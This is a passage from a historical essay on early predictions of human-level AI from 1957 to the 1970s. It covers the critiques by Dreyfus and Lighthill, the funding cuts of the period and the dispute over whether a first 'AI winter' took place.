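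- "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".

The fourth prediction was that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

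None of these feats amounts to strong AI, since a machine could win at chess, prove a theorem and compose a good sonata while being unable to do anything else. Immediately afterwards, Simon made a broader claim. He said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", they could handle the full range of problems to which people had applied their minds. He closed by saying that the way was open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *General AI and the principle of optimism*, 2019).

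This broader claim has no deadline, since the ten-year limit applies only to the other four. Muehlhauser finds its meaning unclear but thinks it sounds as if Simon expected highly general systems within a few decades. That seems right, because Simon expected a computer to be chess champion by 1967 and is unlikely to have meant a century by "a visible future".

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who also worked at RAND, objected within months. In a letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) sarcastically offered a "Principle of Optimism" for people who want to be honoured as prophets in their own time: never make negative predictions. He also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what the words meant. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) responded to the charges that their predictions were incorrect,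 irresponsible and sensationalist. They said they had not explained the words because they meant by them "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", a passage that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. They were therefore not using "think" in the talk as a mere figure of speech.

Simon stood by the predictions for the rest of the century. When the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask for a reference to the one about chess, Simon called all four a highly successful exercise in futurology (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He wrote that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons.

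### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's other famous forecast does have a deadline. He wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of "doing any work that a man can do." *This week in The History of AI*, a web page, traces the sentence to his book *The New Science of Management Decision*. Most people cite it from Simon's *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), which reprints the earlier text. Counting from the reprint wrongly moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985, as in the entry on AGIRecord, an online list of AI forecasts. It also suggests that Simon had five more years of evidence than he did when he made the forecast. The reprint may show that he still believed it in 1965.

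In the original, the sentence comes in the middle of a passage about which jobs people would still have. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or settle two disputes, while a clerk can process ten invoices or settle one dispute. The machine is better at both, but it processes 50 fewer invoices for each dispute it settles, while the clerk processes only ten fewer. As long as machine time is scarce, the firm does best to keep the machine on invoices and give the disputes to the clerk.

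Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs in rough or irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some face-to-face services and some problem solving without a set procedure. Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI.

The principle does not support that conclusion by itself. As the invoices show, people can keep their jobs even when machines are better at every one of them. Simon himself separated the technical question from the economic one, beginning his sentence about machines with "technologically" and the one about people with "economically". RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) makes the same distinction, predicting that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer will depend less on feasibility and more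 on economics.

The context narrows the claim in other ways. Simon wrote of machines in the plural, so a different machine for each kind of work would fulfil his prediction, whereas strong AI is one machine that can do all of it. He also set no limit on cost. If he expected people to keep an advantage in problems that have no set procedure, he may have imagined machines that could solve such problems only slowly or expensively. His essay of the same year, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, which looks ahead to 1985, gives this reading some support. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's view there that people had kept their greatest advantage in using the brain as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", together with their senses, hands and legs.

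The passage therefore weakens Simon's forecast considerably as a prediction about employment, but only slightly as a prediction about what machines would be able to do. Even in that narrower sense, he was predicting that machines would be able to do any kind of human work by 1980.

### Good's changing dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, reached similar dates in a different way. He gave his first forecast in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The lecture was mostly about the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would learn to tell patterns apart by rewarding simple units modelled on nerve cells. Good had reservations about Rosenblatt's work, noting that Rosenblatt had replaced his early mathematical results with new ones and had then said that the new ones were wrong too.

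Good (1959) argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that deciding how much to spend on artificial brains required guessing the chance of success. He estimated that a "really useful" one would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. This estimate assumed that someone would succeed within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not. If he put that chance at, say, 60%, and 20 years was his median estimate, then he gave a useful artificial brain only about a 30% chance of arriving by 1979.

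Good thought the main argument against success was the number of neurons in the human cortex, which he put at about five billion. But he expected small, cheap electronic units within ten years that might work a million times as fast as neurons. He also argued that engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been wasteful and blind, and that programs on ordinary computers had already had some limited success. He predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, and thought people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good suspected that no artificial brain would be much use until it was close to this point, so his date for the first useful one was nearly his date for the explosion.

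Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed a single year for all this, 1978, "for what it is worth", and a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He allowed that machines might reach a ceiling, where they would be extremely useful for retrieving information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people, though he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

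Good no longer named a year in his most famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1964), which he finished in May 1964 and published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. This is a higher standard than human-level AI, but he thought the gap was small. If a machine with ordinary human abilities was possible, he reasoned, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent.

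Good's remarks about money suggest why he no longer named 1978. He thought that simulating every neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, and doubted that anyone would provide even a small fraction of that before seeing a working machine. He expected large grants to follow from what people and computers had achieved together "by say 1980". On that schedule, an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive by 1978.

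In 1970, according to Muehlhauser, Good put the date at about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central estimate had moved from 16 years away in 1962 to 24 years away. Postponing a forecast is reasonable when the work turns out to be harder than expected. But Good had based his dates on general comparisons between electronics and the brain, not on a measured rate of progress, so it is hard to say what evidence he could have used to decide how far to move them.

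### Minsky and McCarthy

Marvin Minsky, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth meeting, made optimistic but less exact forecasts. In 1961, when he was 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. "May" makes this a claim about what was possible, and "our lifetime" allowed about half a century. In 1967 he was more definite. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997. As evidence he cited machines that played games and learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematical problems, and dealt with expressions in ordinary language.

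Minsky shared the Dartmouth organisers' belief that good programs mattered more than new machines. In a 1961 panel discussion, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser, who quotes the exchange, notes that a 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times as fast as a 704.

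John McCarthy's expectations at the time are less certain. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, a goal Moravec called plausible for its time. But Moravec was writing 25 years later, and Muehlhauser found no dated forecast by McCarthy from the 1960s. In 1977, McCarthy told a reporter that such a machine would require conceptual breakthroughs and could take anywhere from five to 500 years.

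### The *Life* article of 1970

The most extreme forecast of the period may have been made up. On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. According to Darrach, Minsky told him that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months the machine would educate itself to genius level, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.

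Minsky denied having said this. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier report in their histories of AI that he wrote a rebuttal of the article when he saw it, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but according to Raphael, the team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything to him.

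Some of the article's mistakes can be identified without relying on anyone's memory. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, collecting rocks and laying bridges across crevices. Crevier says the robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

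The quotation cannot safely be attributed to Minsky. He and Raphael both had an interest in discrediting an article that embarrassed their field, but Minsky objected when the article appeared, before the forecast could have failed, and "three to eight years" is far shorter than the generation he had allowed in 1967. He later explained that he had shared McCarthy's view, with its range of "four to four hundred years", but this does not settle the matter, because Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's endorsement of that range only to 1981.

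Darrach also wrote that he had checked the prediction with other AI researchers. Many thought Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, but all agreed that such a machine would come. A common reply was "give us 15 years", which would mean about 1985. This estimate depends on the same reporter, who doesn't name the researchers, though people who quote the article sometimes treat it as the sober alternative. Darrach also mentioned doubters, including hardware engineers who thought that talk of computers becoming autonomous was "cybernetic hoopla".

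### Licklider, Shannon and Pierce

Some respected people in computing expected much slower progress. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that a study group on the Air Force's future needs did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers, which would leave 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

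Licklider conceded that machines would eventually do most thinking without people, partly to avoid an argument with the enthusiasts. He was more interested in what computers could do in the meantime. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. Computers could take over much of this work without general intelligence. In his plan, people would set the goals, ask the questions and deal with unlikely events, because a computer could follow only the alternatives that its programmer had foreseen.

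In 1950 Shannon listed machine translation among the developments possible in the immediate future. By 1963 he thought the results were only mediocre. He suspected that first-rate translation would require some primitive grasp of meaning, and he called that a formidable step. He still expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He described the possibility that machines might become smarter than people and take over as a bridge "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it".

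He had explained his reasons in the panel discussion of 1961. A computer with enough memory can in principle imitate any other machine, and therefore the brain, if the brain is a machine. But it may do so very slowly, and somebody must first describe the other machine exactly and in full, which nobody could do for the brain. Existing computers were good at long numerical calculations and poor at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. These might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single one had a simple job.

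At the same event, McCarthy told John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, that his picture of computers was static and almost completely false. Pierce, who had said he was no expert on computers, was not persuaded. When Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce called these "nice bets" and asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. The question was fair, because Minsky had set no date for settling the bet.

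### The survey published in 1973

Individual forecasts are a poor guide to what the field believed, because people who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser found only one survey from the period, a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported it in 1973, and *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) also presented the results. Asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% of the respondents chose 20 years or less, 32% 20 to 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. The figures sum to 101% because of rounding.

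The median respondent therefore expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022. More people chose the latest period than either of the others, which is hard to reconcile with Darrach's report two years earlier that 15 years was a common estimate. But more than a quarter expected success by 1992, so Simon and Minsky were not alone in their optimism. The survey did not measure respondents' confidence. It also came at the end of the 1957 to 1973 period, after some disappointments, and the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960.

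| Year | Forecaster | What was to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Chess champion, important new theorem, admired music, psychological theories as programs | By 1967 |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Machines that handle the whole range of human problems | "In a visible future" |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (1972 to 1989), if within a century |
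| 1960 | Simon | Machines technically able to do any human work | By 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines that may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | A machine at Newton's level, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, more probably than not |
| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
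| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* (denied) | Average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1970 | Unnamed researchers, according to *Life* | The same | About 1985 |
| 1972 | Survey of 67 computer scientists | Adult human level | 27% by 1992, 32% from 1992 to 2022, 42% later |

The three dated forecasts of human-level machines made from 1959 to 1962 gave dates between 1978 and 1980, and the Air Force group also chose 1980 for its more limited prediction. This agreement is weak evidence that the date was well founded, because neither Simon nor Good had calculated it from past progress, and twenty years is a natural round number for something that seems likely but not close.

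### From theorem proving to general intelligence

Simon and Minsky did not set out in full their reasons for expecting general intelligence to follow from the early programs. The argument implied by the 1957 talk and the papers on the Logic Theorist runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs already do some things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems.
2. They do them in much the same way as people, by heuristic search.
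3. The same kind of process, with different rules of thumb, is enough for everything else that people do with their minds.
4. Researchers will work out the missing rules and programs quickly, as they have done so far.

The first step was true. The second had some support, although Newell and Simon's own transcripts soon showed that people did not solve logic problems quite as the Logic Theorist did.

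The third step was the weakest, and Simon's definition of an ill-structured problem made this harder to see. Proving a theorem counted as ill-structured because it involved symbols and had no efficient procedure. Drafting a sick-leave policy also counted, but its goal is vague too, so somebody has to decide what a good policy would be before any search can begin. The Logic Theorist never had to make such a decision, because its goals were always exact. GPS had the same limitation, as did the other examples in the talk, where people had specified the motors and chosen the two letters.

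Shannon's requirement of an exact description raises the same difficulty. Researchers could program heuristic search because they could describe it. They had no comparable description of judgment or insight, and a proof in logic did not supply one. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed objections of this kind at length.

The fourth step was doubtful too, because early progress was on small problems. If each step of a solution offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. But a mistake about the pace of progress would only have delayed human-level AI, whereas if the third step was wrong, more work on the same kind of program would never have produced it.

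Good avoided this problem by proposing to copy the brain, so that nobody would have to describe judgment in advance. But his plan had a similar gap, because he assumed that once engineers could build a lizard's intelligence, they could reach a person's mainly by spending more. Shannon answered in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them.

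## Critics, official reviews and funding, 1965 to 1979

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made the most detailed early attack on the forecasts. He rejected the belief that one kind of process lay behind proofs, chess and everything else people do with their minds. Brey (2001) reports that RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its AI research. The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

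### Early success and the first-step fallacy

Dreyfus reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in the first three, while pattern recognition had been hard from the start.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former champion of Connecticut, but chess programs had done less well. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus thought in 1965 that the only improvement since the Los Alamos program was that machines could now play on a full board, though badly.

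Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved simple theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. By the end of 1963 no machine had done so. Dreyfus also pointed out that the most successful theorem prover, written by the logician Hao Wang, did not imitate people. It used no heuristics and proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in less than five minutes. The Logic Theorist's success is therefore weaker evidence about human thinking, since a program could evidently prove the same theorems without working the way people do.

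Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had built an automatic dictionary for translation by 1954. Five American government agencies then spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, but still no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context.

The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. This mistake, treating an early success as evidence that more work of the same kind will reach the final goal, later became known as the first-step fallacy. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the name to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

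Pointing out the fallacy exposes a fault in the argument but cannot show that the goal is out of reach. Some early successes do lead to the final goal. The earliest aeroplanes, for example, flew only short distances, but they were real progress towards crossing the Atlantic. Judging whether an early success is real progress requires knowing what remains to be done. Dreyfus believed that the remaining work in AI required abilities that no digital computer had.

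### The abilities Dreyfus thought were missing

The first was what Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, a vague awareness of things outside the centre of attention. His example was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Newell and Simon estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus argued that this was too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders. He concluded that cues from all over the board must have drawn the player's attention to the rook without the player considering each cue. Programs could work through moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but had no counterpart to fringe consciousness.

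People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Dreyfus thought that Planning GPS, the version that solved a simplified problem first, only appeared to do this. Its designers had sorted the twelve rules of logic before the program ran, into eight that made large changes to an expression and four that made small ones, so the insight into which rules mattered was theirs.

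The third ability was tolerance of ambiguity. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Any reader knows the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A machine would need this fact and unlimited others like it. Dreyfus added that people make a meaning only as precise as they need, so they can understand "Stand near me" without an exact distance. It can mean pressing close when the listener is a child in a crowd, or staying within a mile when the listener is a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

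From these examples Dreyfus drew the much stronger conclusion that digital computers could never master activities such as using ordinary language, and could make only limited progress in complicated formal ones such as chess. A digital computer needs explicit, unambiguous information, and he thought everyday situations could not supply it. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus recommended that people and computers work together for the time being, while researchers looked for an entirely different type of machine in the long run.

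### The replies and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He denied that the field had stagnated and complained that Dreyfus had relied almost entirely on early work from anthologies. Papert argued that researchers in a maturing field turn to specific technical problems, and that an outsider who expects each of them to produce a complete intelligent machine mistakes this for a standstill. Similarly, none of the engineers working on supersonic airliners could have built a whole aeroplane alone.

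Papert also objected that the goldenrod example showed only that a machine would not be infallible, since a person at the races can overlook the goldenrod too. He argued that Dreyfus had shown that some procedures, such as searching a long list item by item, were too slow, and had wrongly concluded that every procedure would be. In Papert's view, Dreyfus had also judged all possible digital computers by the small machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do.

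Dreyfus believed that checkers programs succeeded because they could examine every possibility up to twenty moves ahead, which was impossible in chess. Papert replied that it was impossible in checkers too. With about seven legal moves in each position, there are about 80 quadrillion possible sequences of twenty moves. Samuel's checkers program played well without examining them all and without human intuition, so a chess program might do the same.

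Before writing his reply, Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play against a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus had lost badly. The newsletter of SIGART, a society for people interested in AI, printed the game under a quotation from Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. He was right about the wording, but he had also written that the usual approach to games like chess was doomed and that the limit of progress was probably near. His loss to a program within about two years was evidence against that. But it was only one game against one amateur, and in 1972 chess masters still beat the best programs easily.

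Dreyfus's criticisms of existing programs have held up well. As he argued, people chose the representation and the important differences for GPS, and translation programs lacked the knowledge that readers take for granted. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses, without much confidence, that it would have been persuasive at the time.

Dreyfus's claim about all digital computers was much weaker. A chess player may spot the undefended rook by recognising a familiar pattern, as Newell and Simon's later account of chess skill implies, and a digital computer can store patterns too. Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physical processes. He objected only that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take too long. His conclusion therefore depended on how fast computers might become and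 how much scientists might learn, neither of which he had estimated.

Digital computers later exceeded the limits he had described. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and that chatbots are now widely used. The chatbots support part of his criticism, since they learn language from huge collections of text rather than from rules written by people.

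### The ALPAC report on machine translation

Dreyfus had his best evidence of failure in machine translation, which was also the first field to undergo an official review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in 1966. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored it, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). The committee's chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, whom McCarthy and Minsky had failed to persuade in 1961.

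The committee treated translation as a service the government was buying. It looked at how much translation federal agencies needed, whether there were enough translators, what they cost, and how well readers could understand machine output. It found no shortage of translators, and it judged machine translation to be slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. It defined "machine translation" as useful text that nobody had to edit afterwards. According to a standard textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" in that sense, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of any.

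The same textbook states that the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Haigh writes more cautiously that American funding dried up. The committee had not examined chess programs, theorem provers or robots, and a machine can be a poor purchase for a government office even when the research behind it is sound. The committee's verdict mattered to the rest of AI mainly as an example, because translation was the first of the early hopes that sponsors had funded heavily and then tested against what people could do.

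### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research, and it asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading the literature and corresponding with researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year with several responses, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Haigh writes that the survey's purpose from the beginning was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Lighthill described his task only as giving a general view of the field.

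He sorted the research into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for particular jobs such as reading print, recognising speech or working out the structure of chemicals.
- Category B was "building robots", a label that also covered programs without a body. These imitated human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a chessboard or a table with coloured blocks, without doing useful work.
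- Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system, by building models and comparing them with the findings of psychology and neurobiology.

Lighthill thought that A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than their researchers had hoped. But A was closer to engineering, and C to biology, than they were to each other. Only B could join them into a single subject, and he judged that B had failed.

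Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was that researchers had not recognised the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He applied the idea to a program's store of knowledge, where the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of items. Ten facts can form 120 groups of three, but a thousand facts can form about 166 million. He blamed this growth for the poor results of general theorem provers, in which it quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. It also limited speech recognition, where programs that learned from one speaker after another seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

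Heuristics could limit the combinatorial explosion, but Lighthill regarded them as a concession because they depended on human experience with one type of problem. Chess programs chose moves using a formula for judging positions, which people had based on their own understanding of chess. The computer contributed speed and reliability. Even with this knowledge, after 25 years of work the best programs played only as well as experienced amateurs at an English county club. DENDRAL, a program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements, did better because its designers had built in a great deal of chemistry. If programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of one subject, there was little reason to expect a general program soon.

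The most difficult case for Lighthill was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd had written at MIT for his 1971 thesis. It conversed in English about blocks on a simulated table and could answer questions about its own earlier actions. Lighthill admired the work but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject. Winograd came to a similar view. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that Winograd later said the famous dialogue was carefully scripted and the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even in its small world.

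The survey also shows that some researchers had not given up the early forecasts. In 1972, scientists whom Lighthill called able and respected wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported that most people who had studied the programs thought it unrealistic to expect such general systems in the twentieth century. This view, which he shared, proved correct. He predicted that AI would split up over the next 25 years, with each part joining the field where people used it.

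Lighthill was less fair in suggesting that researchers had overlooked the combinatorial explosion. Shannon had calculated its effect on chess in 1950, and heuristics were meant to contain it. But many researchers had underestimated how much knowledge of each subject this would take. Theoretical work in the 1970s gave Lighthill's argument some support. Researchers found that many central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing were NP-complete or harder, which means that no known method solves every case without the time growing explosively. These results apply to the worst cases, however, and a program may still do well on the cases that come up in practice.

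### Sutherland's and McCarthy's objections

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that B should stand for basic research. Sutherland argued that this research had its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and state the principles behind them, and did not have to be justified by its contribution to automation or the study of the brain.

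McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made much the same objection. He complained that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but none of their papers. His main argument was that Lighthill's three categories left out the subject's central scientific activity, the study of problem solving independently of any application and of how people or animals do it. He also criticized the field, writing that too many papers announced that a computer had done something for the first time without explaining the intellectual mechanism involved.

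Sutherland and McCarthy were right that a science can have aims other than making a product or explaining an organism. Lighthill had made category B look aimless partly by defining it as a bridge to other people's work. He also weakened his case by repeating a theory, which he admitted was highly uncertain, that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. But even if basic research on intelligence was worthwhile, nobody had yet built a program that worked over a wide range of problems. McCarthy's own complaint about the papers may help explain why progress was hard to build on.

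### What governments cut

The Lighthill report had its clearest effect on British universities. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government based its decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities on the report. The introduction to an online edition of the report describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders, lasting almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt to start a large programme came only after a meeting in September 1982.

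American researchers depended much more on the military. ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Haigh describes how ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competition or specific deliverables.

The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, made this much harder. Congress first passed it in 1969, amid concern about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War. It barred the Defense Department from paying for research with no direct relationship to a military function. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973. The agency, which became DARPA in these years, began to ask for a more direct military justification and attached more conditions to its grants, while responsibility for basic research shifted towards the National Science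 Foundation. At the Stanford Research Institute, the ARPA money for the robot project ran out, and Peter Hart, a researcher there, turned to expert systems.

The amendment covered every science that the military paid for, so the losses it caused do not show that Congress thought poorly of AI. One branch of AI did lose its funding because of a technical judgement by researchers in the field. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published proofs that simple versions of neural networks, the family of machines that included Rosenblatt's perceptron, could not perform certain tasks. According to the same textbook, funding for neural-network research soon dwindled to almost nothing.

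### The dispute over a first "AI winter"

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after expectations are disappointed. The phrase dates from the 1980s, but many later accounts also apply it to the years from about 1974 to 1980. Senator's brief history still describes a first winter from the mid-1970s through 1980, marked by the Lighthill report. It attributes this winter to early AI's reliance on logic, which it says could not cope with the scale and richness of real problems.

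Haigh argues that there was no such winter. He accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered, but points out that their members were also the most likely to give speeches and write memoirs, so their experience has shaped the history of the whole field. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the subject, goes further and dates a boom from roughly 1975 to 1985. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he acknowledges that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but says the promise of important applications sustained overall funding from government and industry.

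The available figures cover people and publications much better than money:

| Measure | What the record shows | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| SIGART members | 1,241 in 1973, about twice the number in 1969; 3,500 by mid-1978 | Haigh |
| Members of the ACM, SIGART's parent society | Rose by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978 | Haigh |
| Registrants at the main international AI conference | Nearly 1,000 in 1977 | Haigh |
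| AI textbooks | Seven from 1971 to 1977 | Haigh |
| The phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books | Increasingly common from 1970 to 1980 | Haigh |
| British universities with government support for AI | All but two lost it after the Lighthill report | Muehlhauser |
| US government money for machine translation | Cancelled after 1966 | Muehlhauser |

SIGART's membership is the strongest evidence against a general winter. It nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, which should have been the worst years, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged. But computing was growing quickly too. Haigh reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the beginning of the 1970s and 15,121 in 1980–81, an increase of about 20% a year. SIGART grew only slightly faster than that, so some of its growth may reflect the larger number of computer scientists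 rather than greater interest in AI. Joining a society also takes much less commitment than working in the field. Books that mention AI include those by its critics.

Neither Haigh nor Senator gives a figure for total AI spending in any year of the 1970s. Nor does the passage from Nilsson, so his claim that overall funding held up rests on his authority as someone who was there. Senator's counts of conference papers begin in 1980, so they cannot show an earlier decline. Without yearly budget figures, nobody can say how much American funding fell, or whether it fell at all once money for applications is included.

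The evidence supports a winter in British universities and in American machine translation, where it had begun years earlier, but not in the field as a whole. A general collapse of interest is very hard to reconcile with the growth in members and textbooks. The elite American laboratories were an intermediate case. They lost the freedom to spend military money as they liked, but funding alone did not determine the mood there. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" as a first-year student in 1974. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked more difficult, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

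Confidence that human-level AI was achievable in the next decade or two declined almost everywhere. The histories that Muehlhauser read differ on funding, but all describe most researchers as having begun, by the early to mid-1970s, to see how hard the problem was and to avoid promising quick success. Nilsson recalled that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem solvers to programs with expert knowledge of one subject, partly because general ones had proved hard to build.

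## How expert systems worked

GPS had used the same general methods on every task, with very little knowledge of any of them. From the mid-1960s, Edward Feigenbaum tried the opposite at Stanford, combining a simple method of reasoning with a large amount of knowledge about one subject. He argued that specialists do better than intelligent outsiders mainly because of what they know, so a program with the same knowledge should be able to match them. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred carefully chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a capable professional.

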